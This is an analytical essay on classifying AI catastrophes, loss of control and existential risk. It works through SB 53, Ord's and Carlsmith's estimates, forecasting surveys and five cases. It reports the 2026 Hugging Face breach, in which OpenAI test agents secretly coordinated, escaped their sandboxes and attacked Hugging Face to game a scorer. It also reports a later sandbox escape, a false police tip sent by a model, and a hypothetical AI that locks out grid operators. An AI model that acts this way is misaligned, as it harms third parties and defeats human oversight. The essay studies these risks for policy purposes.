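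The future may also become harder to change without being completely settled. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value (how widely possible futures differ in how good they are) to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. His summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists possible causes, including institutions enforced by AI, a global concentration of power and the first immortal beings. He isn't confident that any of this will happen. If he is right, people may lose some powers for good and keep others, so a classification should name the powers it covers.

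Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much the systems spend without supervision. These figures could show human influence shrinking, but not whether a particular way of regaining it still worked. Governments could check that more directly by testing these methods before they need them. A regulator could order a change that an AI system's owner opposes and check whether the system's behaviour changes. A ministry could run an essential service for a week with the AI switched off. A successful test would show that the method worked on that date, and a failed one would give people a reason to repair it while other methods still worked.

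## Five cases classified

The five cases below show how to apply the six judgements. The first, the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, is real, and the other four are hypothetical. SB 53 defines a risk, but these cases are outcomes, so a case counts under the act if its outcome matches the harm and the conduct in the definition.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In each task of the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of them may be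 impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a service for installing software. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task, but they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

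The documented harm is to data and computers. The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf has since said they stole no critical data, but OpenAI says they collected credentials for the company's cloud services and internal messaging.

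The harm was far below SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The agents' conduct would have qualified, because they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

On control, OpenAI could no longer reliably direct the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. OpenAI could still shut them down, but it didn't realise it needed to. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents that were using the software service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the service, and it took the service offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

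The attack ended partly by itself. Many of the agents' runs stopped around the start of 12 July, for reasons investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software service. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents only on 20 July. It then blocked the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and shut down the family of models mainly responsible. It found the last active version on 29 July.

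People could therefore contain the agents, and stopping them did little harm to anyone else. But the breach is weak evidence that people could stop a system that was trying to survive, because these agents were trying to pass a test.

The last two judgements are easy. Humanity's survival was never in doubt, and although Hugging Face can't get its copied data back, it can change its passwords and repair its servers. The breach is not existential under any of the definitions.

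### What people called the breach

Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers considered the breach the first real-world example of a loss-of-control scenario. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, called it a wake-up call about loss of control and about security at AI companies. OpenAI has preferred other terms, explaining in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the breach mainly as a security issue and later understood that misaligned behaviour had driven it.

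Officials have used both descriptions. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were seeking answers about an AI "security breach". California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to the company's "loss of control". The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing but had made only 27 public. IBTimes UK notes that these were not necessarily 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

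"Loss of control" is correct under a literal reading of the EU wording, since OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents. It is probably wrong under the Singapore Consensus, because OpenAI had a clear path to regaining control once it knew what was happening.

People also disagree about who is to blame for the breach, but the answer doesn't change how severe it was. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on 30 September. California's complaint, by contrast, treats "rogue" systems as a science-fiction fantasy and calls the attack entirely foreseeable.

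Other incidents in 2026 look similar. Booth describes an internal copy of Anthropic's Mythos model that gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that later in the year Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. An agent can endanger somebody with such a tip without breaking into anything. In each case a model did something its developer had not intended, and the reported harm was far below SB 53's threshold.

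Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has said the incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face breach. An analyst should therefore classify them separately and not add their effects to those of the breach.

California's complaint also describes a later containment failure. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent allegedly escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened. If that is accurate, OpenAI had greatly improved its detection but still couldn't reliably stop a run quickly.

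### A pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity

Suppose a cult uses step-by-step instructions from an AI model to build a virus and releases it in one airport. Over two years the virus kills 820 million people, a tenth of humanity. Most farms and factories are undamaged, and within thirty years the survivors have restored trade, industry and health services.

The case qualifies under SB 53 because the model gave expert help with a biological weapon and one release caused the deaths. But if the cult could have found much the same instructions in a textbook, the act would exclude the risk despite the 820 million deaths.

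Nobody lost control of the AI system, and containment depended on how quickly health services could slow the virus.

The pandemic is a global catastrophe, and it meets even the 2016 threshold of killing a tenth of the world's population. It isn't existential under federal law, because people survive. Under Ord's definition the answer depends on recovery, and an analyst writing in the second year wouldn't yet know that the survivors would recover. But to call the pandemic existential then, the analyst would have to argue that most of humanity's potential was probably gone, which would be hard to defend with nine in ten people still alive and most of industry intact. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, it would return to its old size in about eleven years, although rebuilding hospitals and governments could take longer.

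### Seven months without control of the grid

Suppose an AI system that manages electricity and rail freight in three countries stops accepting changes from its operators and locks them out for seven months. Blackouts and shortages kill 6,000 people and cost $2 trillion. Engineers fail three times to remove the system, then rebuild the control centres one by one from clean backups until it is gone.

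This case also qualifies under SB 53. The developer might argue that seven months of blackouts were many incidents rather than one, but a single winter night without heating could kill more than 50 people. The act counts property damage, not lost wages and sales, which might make up most of the $2 trillion cost. Still, only one dollar in 2,000 would have to be property damage to reach $1 billion.

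It is less clear whether this is a global catastrophe. 6,000 deaths are too few by Bostrom and Ćirković's figures, and $2 trillion in damage falls between the amount they consider too little and the amount they consider enough. Under the federal definition, an official would have to decide whether the damage to three countries had significantly harmed civilization worldwide, which it might have done if other countries depended on their exports.

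The judgement about control changes over the seven months. In the second month, after three failed attempts, the engineers had no clear path to regaining control, so even the strict definitions would count the case as a loss of control. By the sixth month they had rebuilt half of the control centres and knew how to rebuild the rest. Stix and colleagues would call the whole episode a bounded loss of control.

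It was never existential. Even in the second month, a pessimist might have put the chance that the system would stay forever at 4 per cent. If permanent control of three countries' infrastructure would destroy a tenth of the value of humanity's future, then on a scale where that future is worth 100, the expected loss was

$$0.04 \times 10 = 0.4$$

which is far below a threshold of 50 or 90.

### Permanent AI rule over healthy people

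Suppose AI systems govern the whole world. People are healthy, prosperous and safe, but they can never change or remove the systems.

People have survived, but they have lost control of the systems and can't contain them. The case assumes that the loss is permanent. An analyst of a real case would have to show this by explaining why every route back to human influence had closed. If the systems still needed human miners or engineers, for example, the analyst should classify the loss as "not yet permanent".

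If the systems came to power without casualties, SB 53 wouldn't count the end of self-government as harm. But if they took power by stealing control of companies worth more than $1 billion, the thefts could meet the act's definition, because it covers unsupervised conduct that would be theft if a human had done it. If the owners had willingly handed the companies over, nothing would qualify.

Federal law would not treat the outcome as existential, because nobody died. Under Ord's definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if most of the good futures open to humanity require people to govern themselves. The analyst should state that condition next to the classification.

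### Disempowerment without an incident

Suppose that between 2030 and 2070, companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AI systems. Each step is legal and most are popular. By 2040 AI systems make most large companies' decisions, but people still staff the army and the power stations. In 2055 the last college that trains grid operators closes. By 2065 machines do nearly all the work of the police and the army. In 2070 voters pass a law to change how the systems allocate land, but the systems keep allocating it as before.

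No system disobeys its owner, so each would pass a test of whether its operator can direct, modify and shut it down. But the systems depend on one another. A bank can replace its AI system only with one that works with every other bank's. An evaluator who tested the systems one at a time would report that people were still in control, even after voters could no longer change what the systems did together.

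Containment fails in a similar way. People could still cut the power in 2065, but that would stop food deliveries, and too few people would know how to restart them.

The date of the classification matters more here than in any other case. In 2040 people have several realistic ways to regain influence, so the loss is not permanent. In 2055 they have fewer, but could still reopen the college. If every other route had also closed by 2070, this would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, again provided that most good futures require human influence. The catastrophe might have happened some years before the vote that revealed it.

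SB 53 would not apply at any stage, because there is no qualifying incident. The outcome would not count as existential under federal law, and it might not count as a global catastrophe either, because that definition refers to "events" and it is hard to identify one here.

### The verdicts

| Case | Catastrophic under SB 53? | Existential under federal law (extinction only)? | Existential under Ord's definition? |
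|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (real) | No, because the harm was too small | No | No |
| Pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, followed by recovery | Yes, unless the model's help was already public | No, but it is a global catastrophe | No |
| Seven months without control of the grid | Yes | No, and it may not be a global catastrophe | No |
| Permanent AI rule over healthy people | Only if the takeover caused enough casualties or property loss | No, but it may be a global catastrophe | Yes, if most good futures require self-government |
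| Disempowerment without an incident | No | No, and it may not be a global catastrophe | Yes, once no realistic route back remains, on the same condition |

Neither of the two cases that clearly qualify under SB 53 meets Ord's definition, and SB 53 might not cover either of the two that may meet Ord's. A company that reports only on catastrophic risk as California defines it could therefore omit both possible existential catastrophes in the table. None of the five cases meets the extinction-only definition, so an official using federal law would need the separate category of global catastrophe to distinguish a breach at one company from the deaths of 820 million people.

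### Errors in written assessments

Some assessments grade an incident by what it might have become. You can recognise them by a paragraph about severity that consists mostly of "could have" and "if" and gives no figure for the harm that occurred. Booth writes that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse than the Hugging Face breach. That is a good reason to worry about the next incident, but it doesn't measure the harm from this one. Greaves's distinction between causing a loss and revealing one applies here, because people learned bad news about AI agents from the breach, but the breach itself didn't destroy any of humanity's future. An assessment should first describe the actual harm, then separately explain how the incident changes the estimated risk.

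Small harm can also make an assessor too relaxed, because agents that did limited damage in one case might do more in another. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so their report is not evidence either way.

Another error is to use deaths as a proxy for permanence. Assessors often do this by putting "existential" at the top of a scale of death tolls, or by calling a disaster that kills hundreds of millions "near-existential". On such a scale, the pandemic looks much closer to an existential catastrophe than permanent AI rule does. An assessor can even rate AI rule as negligible because the entries for deaths, injuries and economic losses are all zero. The assessment needs a separate entry for what people could still rebuild or change, with the evidence for it.

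The mistake of treating every loss of control as existential is easiest to spot by checking who is said to have lost control. An assessment may begin by saying that "operators" lost control of a grid system, refer to "humans" a few pages later, and conclude that "humanity" lost control of AI. This makes the claim far larger without any new evidence. To prevent this, the assessor should name the people who lost control, the system, the ability they lost and the dates.

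Politicians' use of the terms can encourage the same mistake. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Senator Hawley cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry into the breach. Those warnings are a legitimate reason to investigate, since investigators may learn something about larger failures from small ones, but citing them does not classify the breach as an existential risk.

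Assessors also mistake long disasters for irreversible ones. They usually use words such as "permanent" or "indefinite" when their only evidence is how long the problem has lasted. In the second month of the grid case, an assessor could accurately have written that engineers had no working plan, but writing that the system couldn't be removed would have been an incorrect guess.

The last error is to miss harm that does not come from a single incident. It is common in assessments that rely on a log of incidents, where "no reportable incidents this year" becomes "no significant risk". OpenAI had a smaller version of this problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI says that in early July the importance of the agents' communication was not apparent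 to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

Comparing each year only with the one before can hide a large change. Suppose that people can reverse 5 per cent fewer of the decisions AI systems make each year, and a regulator investigates only if the figure falls by at least 10 per cent in a year. The regulator would never investigate. After 40 years the share of decisions that people could reverse would be

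$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$$

or 13 per cent of what it was at the start. If the regulator compared every year with the first one instead, the same 10 per cent rule would prompt an investigation in the third year, when people would still have most of their influence.

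## Estimating and weighing the two risks

Classifying an outcome doesn't settle how likely it is, or how much effort people should put into preventing it. To estimate existential risk, an analyst has to count the routes that pass through a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, and also the routes that lead to permanent loss without one. Sienicki and Sienicki give an equation that amounts to

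$$P(E) = P(C)\,P(E \mid C) + P(E \text{ and not } C)$$

Here *C* is a catastrophe, *E* is an existential outcome, and *P*(*E* | *C*) is the chance of an existential outcome if the catastrophe happens. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and a 20 per cent chance that humanity would never recover from it. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that people permanently lose power without any such catastrophe. Existential risk is then

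$$0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.03$$

or 3 per cent. The equation follows from the rules of probability and is not evidence that any of the inputs is right. It is useful because two people who disagree about the total can find out which input they disagree about.

The share of catastrophes that end in permanent loss, here 20 per cent, depends on the severity threshold. If an analyst lowers the threshold until the chance of a catastrophe rises from 10 to 40 per cent, and humanity would recover from all the added disasters, that share falls to 5 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe that ends in permanent loss is still 2 per cent, because 0.10 × 0.20 and 0.40 × 0.05 both equal 0.02. An estimate of "the chance that a catastrophe turns out to be existential" therefore means little unless the analyst states the threshold.

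That share can also mislead people about whether a policy worked. In the original example, the 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe consists of an 8 per cent chance of one that humanity would recover from and a 2 per cent chance of one that it would not. Suppose a policy halves the first chance and leaves the second unchanged. The chance of a catastrophe falls from 10 to 6 per cent, but the share that ends in permanent loss rises from 20 to 33 per cent. Existential risk is still 3 per cent and a catastrophe is much less likely, but an official who tracked only the share would think the policy had backfired.

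The unrecoverable share of catastrophes can rise even while existential risk falls. If the same policy also prevented a quarter of the unrecoverable catastrophes, 1.5 of the remaining 5.5 percentage points would be unrecoverable. The share would rise from 20 to 27 per cent, while existential risk would fall from 3 to 2.5 per cent. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki recommend comparing the total risk from each branch.

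Estimating the share of catastrophes that become existential is harder when this can happen in several ways. Suppose that after a catastrophe there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction, a 10 per cent chance of permanent collapse and a 10 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment. If these never occur together, the chance of at least one is 25 per cent. If extinction and disempowerment happen only where civilization has also permanently collapsed, it is 10 per cent. If the three are independent, multiplying the chances of avoiding each gives a 77 per cent chance of avoiding them all, so the chance of at least one is 23 per cent.

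### Carlsmith's estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplied the probabilities of a series of premises to estimate the risk, by 2070, of one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and chose 2070 because many of his readers could expect to live that long. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

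| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
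| Some of these systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first four premises give the probability of a very costly disaster, *P*(*C*), which is 13.5 per cent. The last two give the probability that such a disaster becomes an existential catastrophe, *P*(*E* | *C*), which is 0.40 × 0.95, or 38 per cent.

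The 13.5 per cent also covers disasters that may be too small to count as global catastrophes. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires $1 trillion in damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He also cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. The $1 trillion threshold is well below Bostrom and Ćirković's upper figure for a global catastrophe, which was $10 trillion.

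He doubts that a trillion-dollar disaster would necessarily grow into complete disempowerment, especially if AI improved slowly enough for people to react. But he thinks by then "things are looking dire", because whatever made the systems hard to control would still be there. He says he hasn't thought much about the last premise. A reader who gave it 50 per cent, perhaps because AI systems might build a good future themselves, would get a final estimate of 2.7 per cent instead of 5.1.

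Carlsmith called the result highly unstable. When he entered low and high values for every premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. His note announcing the change gave no new figures for the premises, so it doesn't show whether he now expected more disasters or less success in stopping them. He later cut the report to less than half its length for a book. In that version, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he compares advanced AI to "a second advanced species".

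The estimate also depends on his doubts in 2021 about whether the technology would exist by 2070. Anyone who is now sure it will exist by then can set the first premise to 100 per cent, which raises the total to 7.9 per cent if the other figures stay the same.

### Does multiplying bias the answer?

People are often reluctant to call anything more than 90 per cent likely. Six premises at 90 per cent each multiply to 53 per cent, so a long argument can produce a low number just because it is long. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and two others: people find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true, and the conclusion could be true even if one of the premises is false. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits this is a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of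 the six.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to the framing rather than the number of steps. Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while Eli would ask what has to go right before humanity reaches a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The two questions can give very different answers. If safety needs five separate things to go right, and each has a 90 per cent chance, the chance of failure is 41 per cent. But Eli's framing has the opposite bias, because a pessimist can keep adding things that have to go right. An analyst who gets 5 per cent one way and 41 per cent the other shouldn't have much confidence in either figure.

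In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks the third and fourth premises need better support. The usual argument for them is that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all seek it. Thorstad replies that an agent may not pursue everything it would find useful, and may pursue something only within limits. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for existential catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power enough to accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to get it.

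Thorstad thinks examples of misbehaving AI don't show this. One system learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests, but it was very simple. Language models understand far more about what people want. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The conversation with GPT-4o is the weakest part of Thorstad's case, because a model that knows what people want may still do something else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew the attack was outside their task. But they didn't try to seize lasting power over anyone, so the breach doesn't supply the missing argument either. If Thorstad persuaded a reader to halve the probabilities of both premises, the reader would get 1.3 per cent, which is still within Carlsmith's own range.

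### The forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts on particular dangers and superforecasters estimated risks up to 2100 and tried to persuade one another.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports estimates from a tournament of experts and superforecasters. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 20 per cent and of extinction at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put them at 9 and 1 per cent. For AI alone, the AI experts' median estimates were 12 per cent for a catastrophe and 3 per cent for extinction, and the superforecasters' were 2.13 and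 0.38 per cent.

Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought an AI catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone. The experts come out at 25 per cent and the superforecasters at 18 per cent. These figures are rough because a ratio of two medians isn't any one person's estimate. The groups differed by a factor of almost six on the probability of an AI catastrophe, but by much less on whether it would kill nearly everyone. Evidence about whether AI could cause a catastrophe would therefore do more to settle their disagreement than evidence about whether people would survive one.

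Carlsmith's corresponding share was 38 per cent, higher than either group's, even though $1 trillion of damage is a much lower threshold than 800 million deaths. This makes sense because the disasters he considers all involve systems trying to gain power, and he counts permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. A comfortable world under permanent AI rule would satisfy his last two premises but would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction in the tournament. The experts' 3 per cent therefore leaves out some of what Ord means by existential risk.

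There are also reasons to doubt both groups' figures. Superforecasters earned the name on questions that resolve within about two years. Commenters on the announcement point out that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. People who already worried about AI may have been more willing to sign up and stay.

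The estimates also depend on how the organisers ask for them. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A reduction that large would turn 5 per cent into one in 20 million. An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but a commenter replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter a great deal.

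Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument, with rewards for persuading others, barely changed either group's forecasts. It is therefore risky to average the two groups' forecasts and treat the result as a consensus.

### Surveys that merge the outcomes

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed up with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one outcome that grouped extinction with declines in population and very low self-reported well-being. A broad category like this can reveal agreement that a narrower question would hide, but a forecaster who expected widespread misery could give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die.

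The organisation AI Impacts surveyed nearly 2,800 AI researchers in 2023. One question asked how likely "human extinction or severe disempowerment" was. EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* gives the median answer as 5 per cent and the mean as 14.4 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Because the question combined two outcomes, a researcher could answer 5 per cent while thinking extinction almost impossible.

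EA Crux Project lists these figures under the heading "Extinction Probability", along with Carlsmith's estimate and Ord's 10 per cent for AI, although neither Carlsmith nor Ord was estimating extinction alone. The same column includes the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, which is an estimate of extinction. Anyone comparing the entries would conclude that Ord thinks extinction from AI is about 26 times as likely as the superforecasters do, but some of that gap comes from the different definitions.

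| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | About 5% |
| Carlsmith, May 2022 | The same | By 2070 | More than 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 12% |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | 3% |
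| Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | Median 5% |

These are estimates rather than measurements, and most are older than the AI systems people now use. They show that informed people who considered the risk did not treat it as negligible, but not whether it is 1 per cent or 10.

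### Why permanence might outweigh numbers

The usual argument for putting existential risk first is that its losses are permanent. Some arithmetic can test Parfit's ranking of the two nuclear wars, in which killing the last 1 per cent of humanity does more harm than killing the first 99. Let *N* be the number of people alive, *F* the number of future lives at stake and *q* the chance that the survivors of the smaller war recover. If failure to recover loses the whole future, the two differences are

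$$\text{peace to 99 per cent killed} = 0.99N + (1-q)F$$

$$\text{99 per cent to everyone killed} = 0.01N + qF$$

If only people alive today count, Parfit's ranking is wrong, because the smaller war kills 8.1 billion people and the larger one kills only 82 million more. If Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives count as much as present ones, *N* hardly matters, and Parfit is right provided that *q* is more than about a half. His ranking therefore depends on a forecast of recovery as well as an ethical view. On the second view, the analyst who put the chance of recovery at 95 per cent after a pathogen killed 99 per cent of humanity should agree with Parfit, and the analyst who put it at 30 per cent should disagree.

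Bostrom turned the argument into a rule he called maxipok, short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome". An OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. Under this rule, a pandemic that kills 400 million people matters only because it might make permanent loss more likely. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impartial concern, so it doesn't cover what a government owes its citizens or what a doctor owes her patients.

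The rule rests on very large numbers. With 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at stake, cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point saves an expected 100 million lives.

People who don't accept those numbers can still give permanence extra weight, because a society can learn only from disasters it survives. If it runs a 10 per cent chance of some disaster every year, it has a 65 per cent chance of suffering at least one within ten years. After a recoverable disaster, people can find the cause and fix it to prevent a repeat, but they have to fix the cause of an existential disaster before it has ever happened. They may still learn from smaller failures. Carlsmith expects a good number of warnings before any really damaging failure, which is partly why he gives the fourth premise a probability of only 65 per cent.

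Permanent choices also destroy option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. Suppose people are considering whether to hand government over to AI systems permanently. The handover is equally likely to go well, making the future worth 100, or badly, making it worth 0. Keeping human government would make the future worth 60 either way. Waiting twenty years to decide would reduce the future's value by 5, but people would then know whether the handover would go well.

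- Handing over now is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.
- Ruling it out forever is worth 60.
- Waiting and then choosing is worth 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 55 = 75.

The option to decide later is worth 15, the difference between 75 and the best immediate choice. If people could undo the handover, they could try it, and most of the reason to wait would disappear. Carlsmith holds a similar view. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, but he wants people to choose it deliberately, once they understand what is at stake.

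Option value depends on people learning something and acting on it. If twenty years of study settled nothing, the delay would have caused a loss of 5 with no benefit. If an irresponsible government would ignore the results, keeping the choice open is worth even less.

### One choice worked through

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. One would remove a 1 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people, and the other would remove a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction, which would kill all 8.2 billion. Counting only people alive today, the pandemic programme prevents 10 million expected deaths and the extinction programme prevents 8.2 million.

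The pandemic programme is better on that count, but not by much. The extinction programme overtakes it if the loss of all future people is as bad as 1.8 billion deaths today, because

$$0.001 \times (8.2 + 1.8) \text{ billion} = 10 \text{ million}$$

If 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are at stake, the extinction programme is the better choice as long as each future life counts for more than about 1/5,600,000 as much as a present life. So almost anyone who accepts Bostrom's number and gives future people some weight will choose it.

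Some philosophers give no weight to the lives that extinction would prevent. Thorstad cites Jan Narveson's view that the world isn't made better by improving the lives of individuals who would otherwise not exist. On that view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills but deprives nobody else of anything, so the pandemic programme is the better choice. Thorstad also mentions people who think a future without humans might be no loss, because our descendants might suffer or wiser beings might replace us.

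The calculation so far has assumed that humanity would certainly recover from the pandemic. The table shows expected losses without that assumption. Every row except the first counts future lives equally.

| Assumption | Pandemic programme prevents | Extinction programme prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 10 million | 8.2 million |
| 10<sup>16</sup> future lives count, and recovery is certain | 10 million | 10 trillion |
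| The same, with a 5% chance of no recovery | 5 trillion | 10 trillion |
| The same, with a 15% chance of no recovery | 15 trillion | 10 trillion |

The ranking changes back when the chance of no recovery passes about 10 per cent, because 1 per cent × 10 per cent equals the 0.1 per cent chance of extinction. Someone who follows maxipok strictly could therefore still spend the whole budget on pandemics.

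### When the probabilities are too small to trust

Nobody can tell whether a project has cut existential risk by one part in a trillion or raised it by the same amount. Yet if 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake, a cut that small saves an expected 10,000 lives, which would justify taking money from a malaria charity that would certainly save 9,000. People's estimates of the risk are too unreliable to support such a decision, since asking for odds instead of percentages can shift their answers by a factor of a million.

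This is a good reason to reject arguments that use enormous stakes to make up for a negligible probability. It is a weaker reason to ignore AI risk, since the estimates above mostly lie between a fraction of 1 per cent and about 10 per cent, and governments prepare for less likely disasters. The same difficulty arises when a donor asks what a particular project will achieve, because the whole risk may be 5 per cent while the project's effect on it is impossible to measure. Donors therefore have to judge the project by something they can observe, such as whether it makes a shutdown drill succeed.

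Another way to avoid the problem is to deny that value can grow without limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from Forethought, describes a future in which a hundred billion people live free, happy lives on a flourishing Earth. Most people wouldn't trade that future for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. If value has a ceiling, a tiny chance of an astronomical future no longer dominates every decision. But a ceiling also makes a nearly ideal future easier to reach. Most of the value at stake would then depend on survival, which is a reason to follow maxipok.

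### What delay costs

Slowing AI development might give researchers time to make it safer. It would also postpone benefits such as new medicines, and the deaths of people waiting for them are irreversible too. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths, or about 0.73 per cent of everyone alive. If only people alive today count, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.73 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay has to lower it by more than about 3.7 points.

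These figures are demanding but not absurd for someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent. By this calculation, someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent should reject the delay, because even removing the whole risk would save too few lives to justify it.

Counting future people changes the result. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that the universe's resources will last for billions of years, so delaying their use by a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of what humanity could do with them. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

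The harm from delaying advanced AI is a serious objection for people who care mostly about those now alive, but a minor one for people who give future generations equal weight. For both groups, delay is worthwhile only if it makes AI safer. If only the most careful developers pause, the delay could lead to deaths and also raise the risk.

### Futures that are neither saved nor lost

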